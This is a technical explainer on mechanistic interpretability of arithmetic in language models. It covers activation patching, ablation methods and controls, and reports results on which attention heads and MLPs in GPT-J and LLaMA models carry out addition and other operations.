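# Disabling Arithmetic in Language Models by Ablating Attention Heads and Neurons

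## How a language model does a sum, and what it would mean to disable this

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nobody programs it to add; it learns arithmetic from its training text. It can do short sums in a single pass, without writing out any working. Since about 2023, researchers have been tracing which internal parts of a model do this. Some have also switched those parts off to see whether the model loses the ability to calculate but still writes, translates and recalls facts as before. This tests whether a component really does the calculating, since sums should then fail without it. The results also matter to people who want to remove an ability from a model, because they need to know whether they can do so without affecting its other abilities. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because anyone can check the answer to a sum.

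### From "3 + 5 =" to "8"

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or signs. "3 + 5 =" makes four of them. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters). That vector is the start of a running state, which the model keeps separately for each position in the text and which researchers call the residual stream. The state passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

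$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the state at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m$ is what its feed-forward block, or MLP, adds.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from every earlier one, and copies information from the positions where the two match well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the heads to routers. The model has to produce its answer at the last token, "=", whose vector initially contains nothing about 3 or 5, so heads at that position have to copy in information about the two operands and the plus sign.

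The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the running state and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Once information about the operands has reached the "=" position, neurons in the later layers respond to the combination, and the vectors they add push the state towards "8". Many of these neurons respond to rough numerical patterns rather than to one particular sum. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the state at the last position with that token's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the sum right, "8" has the highest probability.

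### Where the account comes from

This division of labour between attention and MLPs goes back to Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave models pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers, such as "2 + 4 =" and "3 + 5 =". They ran the model on the first question and saved the output of one block, meaning one layer's attention or one layer's MLP at one position. Then they ran the second question with the saved output pasted in. This is activation patching. If the answer shifts from 8 towards 6, the block was carrying something that the answer depends on. Their measure, the indirect effect, combines the relative gain of the pasted-in result $r$ with the relative loss of the original result $r'$:

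$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{g + l}{2} - 1, \qquad g = \frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}, \quad l = \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}$$

$P$ is the probability before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it, so $g$ is the factor by which the swap raises the probability of $r$ and $l$ the factor by which it lowers that of $r'$. Suppose a swap raises the probability of "6" from 2% to 10% and lowers that of "8" from 80% to 40%. Then $g$ is 5 and $l$ is 2, and the indirect effect is 2.5.

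In GPT-J, the large effects were at the first MLP on the operand tokens and, on the last token, at attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. These effects alone don't show which blocks hold the operands and which hold the result, since both change between the two questions. So Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Blocks that carry the operands should still have an effect here, but blocks that carry the result should not, because the swap replaces 32 with 32. The effects at attention hardly changed, but the share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) that came from last-token MLPs in the second half of the network fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The drop was similar in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic.

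Another result links the late MLPs to arithmetic ability. Pythia initially answered only 0.9% of three-operand questions correctly. After some training on them, it answered 39.7% correctly, and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Later work on newer models mostly agrees. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), interventions on Llama 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2 also suggest that operand information reaches the last position through attention, and *All for One* (2025) shows particular heads in Llama-3-8B attending from the last token to each operand. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) translated intermediate states into tokens and found operands after attention blocks and never after MLPs, as expected, but mostly only one of the two. The other must also reach the last position, or the model could not answer, and the paper conjectures that it travels in a less explicit form.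 Ablating only the heads that visibly carry numbers may therefore miss some of the operand information.

To test whether these sites serve arithmetic in particular or anything involving numbers, Stolfo and colleagues tried two other tasks on GPT-J. The late MLPs had a share of 8.7% when the task was to find a number in the prompt (for example, reading how many of each of two things Paul has, then saying how many he has of the second) and 4.2% when it was to answer factual questions about capitals and birthplaces. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 output coordinates of the layer-19 MLP by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. (They call these coordinates neurons, but the neurons described above are different and sit inside the block.) Sums in digits and sums in number words shared half of their top 400. Sums and factual questions shared 9 to 10%, which is what chance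 predicts, while sums and number-finding shared 22 to 23%, which is low but more than twice chance. This suggests that damage aimed at arithmetic has a fair chance of sparing facts but a lower chance of sparing other uses of numbers.

### Taking a part away

Stolfo and colleagues swapped outputs between questions without removing any. Ablation removes a component's output and replaces it with zero, an average, or its value on some other input. The experimenter leaves the rest of the network as it was and runs the model again. If the model now fails at sums, the component was necessary for them. Ablation resembles a brain lesion, but the experimenter can choose the damage, undo it, and repeat it on thousands of questions.

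A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that jointly produce a behaviour. A set is the circuit for addition if addition fails without it (necessity) and it can add on its own (sufficiency). *Assign and Add* (2026) gives a clear example of sufficiency in a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. The path through the second layer's attention and MLP, isolated from everything else, gave the right answer for 99.94% of pairs of constants.

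Finding a circuit that a model needs for arithmetic doesn't show what else that circuit does. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) ablated the units of a word-repeating network one at a time. Removing unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both real and invented words. The damaged network was stopping too early, so the high error rate alone doesn't show that the unit is specific to repeating words. Similarly, an ablation that ruins arithmetic could have ruined the model's ability to read the question or finish an answer, so accuracy has to be measured on other tasks as well as on sums.

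### What counts as arithmetic

People use "arithmetic" for several tasks besides calculating, so it helps to distinguish four. Calculating means producing a result that is not in the input, as in 47 + 38. Handling numerals means reading, copying or converting them, such as finding the number of apples in a sentence or writing 48 as "forty-eight". Comparing means telling which of 48 and 53 is larger, or putting numbers in order. Solving a word problem means working out from a story which operation applies and then calculating, so a wrong answer can come from either step.

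In people, brain damage can impair some number skills and spare others. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, sorted the tests from 27 published cases of damage to the left parietal lobe into calculation, approximation, converting numbers between formats, and counting and order. Damage around the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in that lobe, was associated with poor approximation but not reliably with the other impairments. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, describes a patient, Mr N, who could not reliably add 2 + 2 but could say which of two two-digit numbers was larger. Another patient failed at approximation but could still do some exact sums from memorised facts.

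Evidence from brains can't establish whether a language model separates these abilities in the same way, but the four abilities need to be tested separately in models too. If an ablated model fails at 47 + 38 and also fails to identify 53 as larger than 48, it may have lost a general ability to handle numbers rather than only the ability to calculate.

### Why selective failure, and why in both directions

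A network that is damaged badly enough will fail at sums, but it will also fail at most other tasks. A dissociation, which means losing one ability while keeping another, is more informative, and neuropsychologists have spent a century working out how to interpret dissociations.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large lesions in the language areas of the left hemisphere. Their grammar had gone. Shown two pictures and asked which one matched a sentence like "The man killed the lion", they scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, where guessing gives 50. On written sums the same men scored as follows:

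| Test (maximum) | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences (100, chance 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |

Varley and colleagues' patients also knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 differ, though they could not tell from a sentence who killed whom. Brain scans of healthy people had shown language areas active during calculation, but Varley and colleagues point out that activity cannot show that an area is needed, as lesions can. For the same reason, testing whether a language model needs a component for arithmetic requires ablating it as well as tracing its activations.

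On its own this is a single dissociation, and it may only show that grammar is more demanding than number and that general damage affects the more demanding task first. If so, no patient should lose number and keep grammar. Butterworth (1999), in *When brains don't count*, reports such a patient, an Italian hotel-keeper he calls Mrs Gaddi, whose stroke had damaged the left parietal lobe. Her spoken language was unimpaired and she made no mistakes on tests of reasoning, but she could not count past four, and when asked whether 5 or 10 was larger she guessed 5. Together the two reports make a double dissociation. Dowker applies the same logic within arithmetic. Some patients subtract much worse than they add, which might only mean that subtraction is harder, but another patient was much worse at addition.

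Mrs Gaddi lost the ability to compare numbers as well as to calculate, so her case separates number from language but does not isolate calculation. These patients are also exceptional. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, roughly 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers and 20 to 40% with language, and the two often occur together. A double dissociation shows that two abilities can separate under the right damage, but not that they usually do or that they share no machinery.

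Task difficulty is, if anything, a bigger concern for models than for patients. A sum has one right answer and a near miss scores nothing, whereas a mildly damaged model can still write passable prose. An ablation that ruins sums but spares prose may therefore show only that sums are easier to disrupt. The best evidence against this is another ablation of similar size that harms language but spares sums. The kind of component damaged matters as well as the amount of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damaging MLPs made the output more vague, formulaic or off-topic, while damaging attention produced a different profile of errors.

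### A skill is not a list of facts

Most work on making models forget concerns facts or documents. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) formally defines the task using a finite list of items, $\mathcal{K} = \{k_1, \ldots, k_n\}$. For any query, the probability that the model reveals an item on the list must stay below some small $\varepsilon$, while its general capability stays about the same. One can check success item by item.

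Addition has no such list, because numbers below 1,000 already make a million ordered pairs and the procedure that handles them also handles larger numbers. A model that refuses or garbles every sum in a training set may still get other sums right. *Position* (2026), a paper about loose use of the word "unlearning", calls this kind of ability a derived capability, meaning one that generalises beyond the examples that produced it. It warns against treating "not answering" as proof of removal. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, treat removing a skill as a separate task, and mathematics is one of the skills they target.

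Some arithmetic is factual recall. A model may well have seen "3 + 5 = 8" so often that it can recall the answer without calculating, just as people do with 7 × 8. Reciting familiar times tables doesn't show that someone can calculate, so Varley and colleagues also tested S.A. on the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which people rarely memorize. He got all 36 right, as he had on the 2, 5 and 10 times tables, but took 508 seconds instead of 115. Ablation experiments need a similar check, because a model that has lost addition should fail on both 47 + 38 and "forty-seven plus thirty-eight", whether or not the experimenter used either of them to choose which parts to switch off.

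## Preparing the tests: prompts, comparison tasks and kinds of ablation

An ablation experiment compares a model's scores before and after the experimenter disables one or more of its components. The result depends on the components chosen, the test questions, the values that replace the missing outputs, and the other tasks used for comparison. Experimenters have to settle these choices before they ablate anything, and small differences in them can change the conclusion.

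### Choosing the sums

Most experiments use sums whose answer is a single token, so the model has to finish the calculation in one pass and the experimenter can read the whole answer from the next-token probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues kept their operands and results between 1 and 300 because the tokenizer splits larger numbers. This isn't possible with some models. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models and early Llama models split every number into digits.

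A model that splits numbers into digits learns a different task, because at each step it only has to produce the next digit. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit addition, some writing the answer as one token and others writing it digit by digit, starting with the units. They then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the running state at "=". In the one-token models, all three digits were readable by the last layer. In the digit-by-digit models, only the digit about to be written was readable, and accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. How the models split the operands made little difference. An ablation at the "=" position therefore tests only part of the calculation in a model that writes its answer digit by digit.

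For the same reason, scoring only the first answer token is risky. Suppose an ablation destroys carrying, and the model answers 47 + 38 with 75. The first digit is wrong here, but 55 of the 100 pairs of final digits need no carry, so on random sums the first digit would still be right more than half the time. If the ablation garbled only the last digit, first-token scoring would miss the damage. Yet of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, only about 10% reported how their models split numbers, and 69% compared models that split numbers differently without reporting it.

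*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for methods that locate circuits, and arithmetic is one of its tasks. The arithmetic task has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits, in six wordings that range from "27 + 64 =" to "How much is 27 plus 64?". *MIB* leaves Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 out of its arithmetic circuit scores because both split numbers into digits. To measure these models' accuracy, it lets them write as many digits as the right answer has and accepts only an exact match.

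Using several prompt wordings reduces the risk of selecting components that only recognise one format. Sums written in number words are a harder test. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located circuits using sums in digits, then tested models on sums in verbal formats. Models engaged the digit circuit more on the sums they got right than on those they got wrong, and accuracy was near zero where a model barely engaged it. It therefore makes sense to select components using digits and keep number words for testing, provided the model could do sums in words before ablation.

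### Keeping only the sums a model gets right

Researchers often test only on sums that the intact model gets right, because ablation can't remove an ability the model lacks. For one part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model fails on either the sum or an altered version of it. They also focus on models that score at least 75% on a task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) kept this rule when they ran a competition on the benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Llama 3.1 8B passes, with 96% on addition and 88% on subtraction, but the heavily studied GPT-2 Small scores only 0% and 10%.

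This filter biases the results because accuracy starts at 100%, so any disturbance can only lower it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 sums right, and an ablation makes it get 8 of those wrong but 6 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% on the filtered sums, but only from 80% to 78% on all 100.

Filtering out the sums a model gets wrong also hides part of how the model works. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether known circuits reproduce their models' wrong answers and found that they often reproduce these less well than the right ones. A reasonable compromise is to locate components using only the sums the model gets right, but report the effect of ablating them on all the sums. An experimenter who filters the sums also needs to filter the comparison tasks in the same way. Otherwise, accuracy before ablation will be 100% on arithmetic but lower on the other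 tasks.

### Pairing each sum with an altered prompt

Activation patching needs a second prompt, and it can only detect what differs between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them finds components that process the landmark, but not those that register that the sentence is in English or about a location.

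The simplest way to vary a sum is to change its operands, but patching between 27 + 64 and 42 + 29 misses any component that detects that the task is addition, because both prompts are additions. To find those components, Stolfo and colleagues also changed the operator, as in "the sum of 11 and 7" and "the product of 11 and 7". An experimenter can also remove the calculation, for example by changing "The sum of 27 and 64 is" to "The larger of 27 and 64 is". The numbers stay the same, but the answer is now in the prompt.

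MIB comes with seven altered versions of every sum. One has random operands, four change a single digit, and two change whether a column carries (as when 27 + 64 becomes 21 + 60, so that nothing carries from the units). The original and altered prompts should match token for token apart from the change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens this way. The main alternative is to add random noise to the prompt's token vectors, which may put the model into states it never normally reaches.

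### Zero, mean and patched ablation

The replacement value can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt, either the altered partner or a random one (patched ablation).

A hypothetical neuron shows how much the choice can matter. It fires at 6 when the answer to a sum is in the eighties and at 2 otherwise. One sum in ten has an answer in the eighties, so the neuron's average is 2.4. Each unit of firing adds 0.5 to the logits (final scores) of answers in the eighties. On 47 + 38, the logit of the right answer, 85, is 1.9 higher than that of the next-highest answer, 75.

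| Replacement | New firing | Change in lead | New lead of 85 over 75 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.0 | −1.1 | 75 |
| Mean | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 85 |
| Value from 21 + 12 | 2 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 75 |
| Value from 52 + 37 | 6 | 0 | 1.9 | 85 |

Zeroing makes the neuron look most important, and patching from 52 + 37 makes it look useless, because 89 is also in the eighties. The neuron's contribution specific to this sum is the difference between firing at 6 and firing at 2, which is worth 2.0. Zeroing also removes the baseline firing of 2, which is present on every sum and which the rest of the network was trained with.

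The table also shows a problem with accuracy as a measure. Mean ablation and patching from 21 + 12 have almost the same effect on the lead, but one leaves the answer right and the other makes it wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer differences between logits when searching for components. They warn against probabilities as well, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 50% to 88%. Accuracy is better suited to the final test, which only checks whether the model can still add.

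Patching can make a model answer incorrectly without disabling its arithmetic. If an experimenter patches enough components from 21 + 12 into 47 + 38, the model may answer 33, which is wrong but still the result of addition. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that patching lowered accuracy most, which it attributes to the patched values pushing the model towards a wrong answer. Patching from a partner prompt also needs a new partner for every input, whereas zeros and averages can stay in place permanently.

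### Why zeroing can do unrelated damage

Later components have only learned to handle the running states that occur in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component with no role in a task can push the state outside that range and stop later components that do have a role from working properly. The model would then get sums wrong even though the zeroed component plays no part in computing them.

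Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. What they call spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may make the prompt look like a different one or conflict with what other components convey. To keep spoofing as low as possible, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least harm:

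$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. A constant contains no information about $x$, so fixing the component at one removes everything it conveyed about $x$. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can change the prediction less than $a^*$ does on average. A value from a randomly chosen prompt can't either, because its average effect is an average over the effects of constants.

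Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 Small with a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as patching from random prompts. So nearly nine-tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself rather than the missing information. Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with one from carefully matched altered prompts. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zeroing. However, their constant is tuned to one task, so an experimenter who tunes it on sums still has to check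 how it affects prose.

The problem gets worse as the ablation gets larger. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed all connections outside its circuits, 71 to 95% of the total, and accuracy fell below 0.5% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. Without zeroing, the circuits kept 14 to 68% accuracy.

Zeroing is sometimes the better choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found it significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image-recognition networks, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found it more stable in models that score other models' answers. One possible reason is that many neurons are inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for them. The choice may hardly matter when ablating weights rather than outputs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* replaced damaged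 weights with the average of their whole matrix and got nearly the same result as with zeros, because that average is close to zero.

### How far the result depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and which token positions to change. They retested a well-known circuit for IOI in GPT-2. Its discoverers had ablated everything outside the circuit and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. With other reasonable choices, Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging first.

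Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by zeroing, which destroys the positional information, but not if it is tested by patching, which replaces that information with an identical copy. They conclude that the kind of ablation partly defines the task.

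More recent circuits are just as sensitive to the kind of ablation. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a Llama-3.2-3B circuit for completing code documentation scored zero when mean ablation replaced patching, although one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which relies on zeroing, repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason. A claim that arithmetic depends on certain heads is much stronger if it holds under at least two kinds of ablation.

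Redundancy can hide a component's role whatever replacement value is used. If either of two components is enough to compute a sum, ablating only one changes nothing, so testing components one at a time will miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. Components therefore need to be tested in groups as well as individually.

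MIB gives a sense of how well researchers can already locate arithmetic. It scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the altered sum. $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same $m$ as the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure the distance from 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so the best possible score is 0. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.00. A simpler method scored 0.01 when it used patching to find the circuit and 0.07 when it used averages. This comparison gives patching an advantage because MIB also uses patching to evaluate the circuits.

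Few entrants in the later competition submitted arithmetic results. Arad and colleagues report one method that scored 0.01 and another that scored 0.54. This measure leaves little room for improvement, but a good score only shows that a circuit is sufficient for simple sums. Mueller and colleagues point out that removing only part of a circuit is often enough to hurt performance, so a failure after ablation doesn't show that the experimenter has found the whole circuit.

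They had much less success with the individual steps of a sum. They looked for the place where a model represents the carried 1 and tried to change only that. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answer changed as predicted in at most 65% of cases, and in Gemma 2 the results were at chance. The models may not have a separate carrying step, or they may represent it in a form that these methods can't detect.

### Matched random controls

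Removing fifty neurons may do some harm whichever fifty they are. A matched random control measures this harm by removing the same number and kind of components, chosen at random. Ideally, they come from the same layers, since damage to an early layer affects everything after it, and the draw is repeated several times. In *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the connections of the IOI circuit reduced median accuracy across eight models to 0.52, while cutting equally many random connections left it at 0.98, so the number of connections cut can't explain the difference.

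Still, a random set of components is a weak control, because many components do very little on any given prompt, and ablating almost any set of active ones will do more harm. A stricter control uses components that are about as active on sums as the chosen ones, or components that matter for some other task. Ablating components that matter for another task can also supply the other half of a double dissociation.

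### A graded set of comparison tasks

To tell a loss of calculation from a broader loss, an experimenter needs comparison tasks at several distances from arithmetic.

| Task | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying numerals | Repeat the number 48 | The model can't read or write numerals |
| Comparing numbers | Which is larger, 48 or 53? | It has lost track of size |
| Reading dates | Find the year of a battle in a short passage | It has trouble with numerals even as labels |
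| Purely verbal tasks | Name the capital of France | The damage is general |

If the model fails at sums but passes everything else, there is good evidence that it has lost the ability to calculate. If it also fails at comparing numbers but can still copy and read dates, it has probably lost a sense of quantity, much as Mrs Gaddi did. The other tasks should resemble the sums in length and wording and also have one-token answers, because differences in format could affect the scores.

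The comparison tasks should also be about as difficult for the model as the arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that almost all the models tested were perfect at sorting numbers and at picking the largest or smallest, but those that did not reason at length first did very poorly on multiplication and division. If a task is too easy, ablation can do a lot of damage before the score drops below 100%. To make comparing numbers harder, the experimenter can use longer numbers that differ only in a late digit, and adjust them until the undamaged model scores about as well as it does on sums.

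### Percentage points and relative drops

Even with good controls, the same accuracies can tell different stories. Suppose an ablation has these effects:

| Task | Chance | Before | After | Points lost | Relative drop | Relative drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 90% | 45% | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Comparing two numbers | 50% | 98% | 74% | 24 | 24% | 50% |
| Hard trivia | 0% | 12% | 6% | 6 | 50% | 50% |

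In percentage points, addition lost almost twice as much as comparing and more than seven times as much as trivia, so the ablation looks selective. Relative to where each task started, addition and trivia both lost half. Comparing seems to have come off lightly, but a model that guesses gets 50% on it, so only the part above chance reflects ability. With accuracy $b$ before, $a$ after and $c$ for guessing, the drop above chance is

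$$\frac{b-a}{b-c}$$

For the comparing task, this is 24 out of 48. By this measure, the model lost half of its ability on each of the three tasks, so the ablation wasn't selective at all.

Relative drops can mislead too. A task that falls from 4% to 1% has lost three-quarters of its score, but on a test of 100 questions that is only three answers and could easily be luck. It is safest to report each task's accuracy before and after ablation, with the chance level, the number of questions and the result of the random control, so that readers can work out either kind of drop.

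## Finding and ablating the attention heads

A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 in all, which is few enough to test every one. A typical search for the heads that matter to arithmetic goes like this:

1. Collect sums that the model gets right, and pair each with an altered prompt that needs no calculation.
2. Replace one head's output at the last token with its output on the altered prompt, and record how far the correct answer's score falls. Repeat for every head.
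3. Rank the heads by their average effect.
4. Ablate the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, measuring accuracy each time.
5. Do the same with heads in random order.

Patching single heads only picks out candidates. The last two steps test them as a group and against a matched random control.

### The heads that LLaMA2-7B needs

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, followed these steps with LLaMA2-7B. For addition, they generated 10,000 prompts from 36 templates. Their altered prompts kept the numbers and removed the calculation, so that "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They define the causal effect of head $n$ on prompt pair $i$, and its average over the set of pairs $\Omega$, as

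$$s_n^{(i)} = \frac{\text{logit}_p - \text{logit}_o}{\text{logit}_o}, \qquad \bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\Omega|} s_n^{(i)}$$

Here $\text{logit}_o$ is the correct answer's logit in the original run and $\text{logit}_p$ is its logit after patching. During the patch, all other heads keep their original outputs but the MLPs are recomputed. The measure therefore includes a head's direct effect and its effect through the MLPs, but not its effect through later heads. If patching lowers the logit from 20 to 17.2, the effect is −14%, which is about what Zhang and colleagues found for head 12.22 (layer 12, head 22, counting both from 0). They call a head "key" if patching it lowers the logit by more than 5%.

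These percentages have no absolute meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit would change them without changing the model's probabilities. The formula also leaves out changes in the logits of wrong answers. The ranking is more informative than the 5% cutoff, and the ablations are a better test than either.

Fewer than 5% of the heads had a marked effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. MLPs before layer 17 had almost no effect on the answer, while later ones had effects of around 10%. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern.

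Zhang and colleagues then ablated heads cumulatively, replacing each head's output with its average over the altered prompts. Accuracy fell by about 70% when they ablated heads in order of importance, but by no more than about 2% when they did so in random order. Ablating just the top ten heads, 1% of the total, lowered accuracy by 69%. The intact model got all of these sums right, so it still got about three in ten right without those heads.

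Ablating the heads also lowered scores on problems that weren't used to select them. On SVAMP, a public set of short word problems, the score fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. This relative drop of 66% is close to the drop on the original sums, so the heads' effect isn't limited to the wordings that Zhang and colleagues wrote.

They also repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of longer school word problems. Six of the ten most important heads were the same as before, which made it possible to ablate the shared heads and the new ones separately:

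| Heads ablated | Fall on the original sums | Fall on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Six heads on both lists | 56% | 52% |
| Four heads on the GSM8K list only | 2% | 26% |

The GSM8K drops can't be percentage points on the full test, because the intact model scores only 14.6% on it. The four extra heads attend mainly to words and punctuation, such as "GB" and the full stop. They are a stricter control than random heads, and ablating them barely reduces accuracy on plain sums. This result also suggests that reading a word problem and calculating its answer depend on partly different heads.

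The heads that matter for plain arithmetic problems attend to the operands (heads 12.22 and 13.11) or the operator (heads 11.8 and 14.2), whether the operator is a sign or a word such as "times". Many of the key heads were the same for all four operations. The lists for addition and subtraction were almost identical, while those for multiplication and division were longer. For exponentiation, Zhang and colleagues found five key heads, including the four above, and removing them lowered accuracy by 62 to 66%, depending on the wording.

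### Different heads for different operations

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, ablated all 1,024 heads of the original Llama-7B directly, without patching. They set one head's parameters to zero at a time and ran the model on 1,600 two-digit problems covering four operations in four wordings each. Llama-7B was trained separately from LLaMA2-7B, so the two models' head numbers don't correspond.

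For 976 heads, average accuracy fell by 2 points at most. That leaves 48 heads, or 4.7%, which is close to the share that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B. The 976 also serve as a control, since they show that the loss of a typical head does very little. Only three heads cost the model 10 points or more. These are the accuracies for the five most important heads:

| Task | Intact | Without 17.22 | Without 15.9 | Without 14.19 | Without 15.23 | Without 16.1 |
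|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 74.8% | 53.4% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 79.1% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 29.5% | 13.8% | 43.8% | 47.1% |

Ablating head 17.22 cuts the model's addition accuracy by more than half but its division accuracy by only 3 points. Ablating head 14.19 cuts division accuracy by almost three-quarters but addition accuracy by only 4 points. This is a double dissociation between the two operations. The fragility of division can't explain why ablating head 17.22 hurts addition far more, though division may well be the more fragile skill, since the intact model gets only half of the divisions right.

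These accuracies are averages over the four wordings. Yu and Ananiadou also report relative falls, but according to their appendix these come from a single wording, the bare equation. On that wording, zeroing head 17.22 lowers accuracy on two-digit addition from 94.5% to 39.3%, a relative fall of 58.4%. The averages are a better guide to how much accuracy depends on a head, but only the single-wording results cover one-digit and three-digit problems. In those results, head 17.22 isn't always the most important one for subtraction. Accuracy on two-digit subtraction falls from 80.0% to 37.9% without head 17.22 and to 33.9% without head 16.1.

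Multiplication has no comparable head. The model gets 93.0% of one-digit products right, and still gets 85.4% right after the most harmful single ablation, so its poor accuracy on two-digit products isn't the reason. Yu and Ananiadou don't explain this. Several heads may perform the same function, which would fit the longer list of multiplication heads in LLaMA2-7B. But division also has a long list in LLaMA2-7B, and it still depends heavily on one head in Llama-7B.

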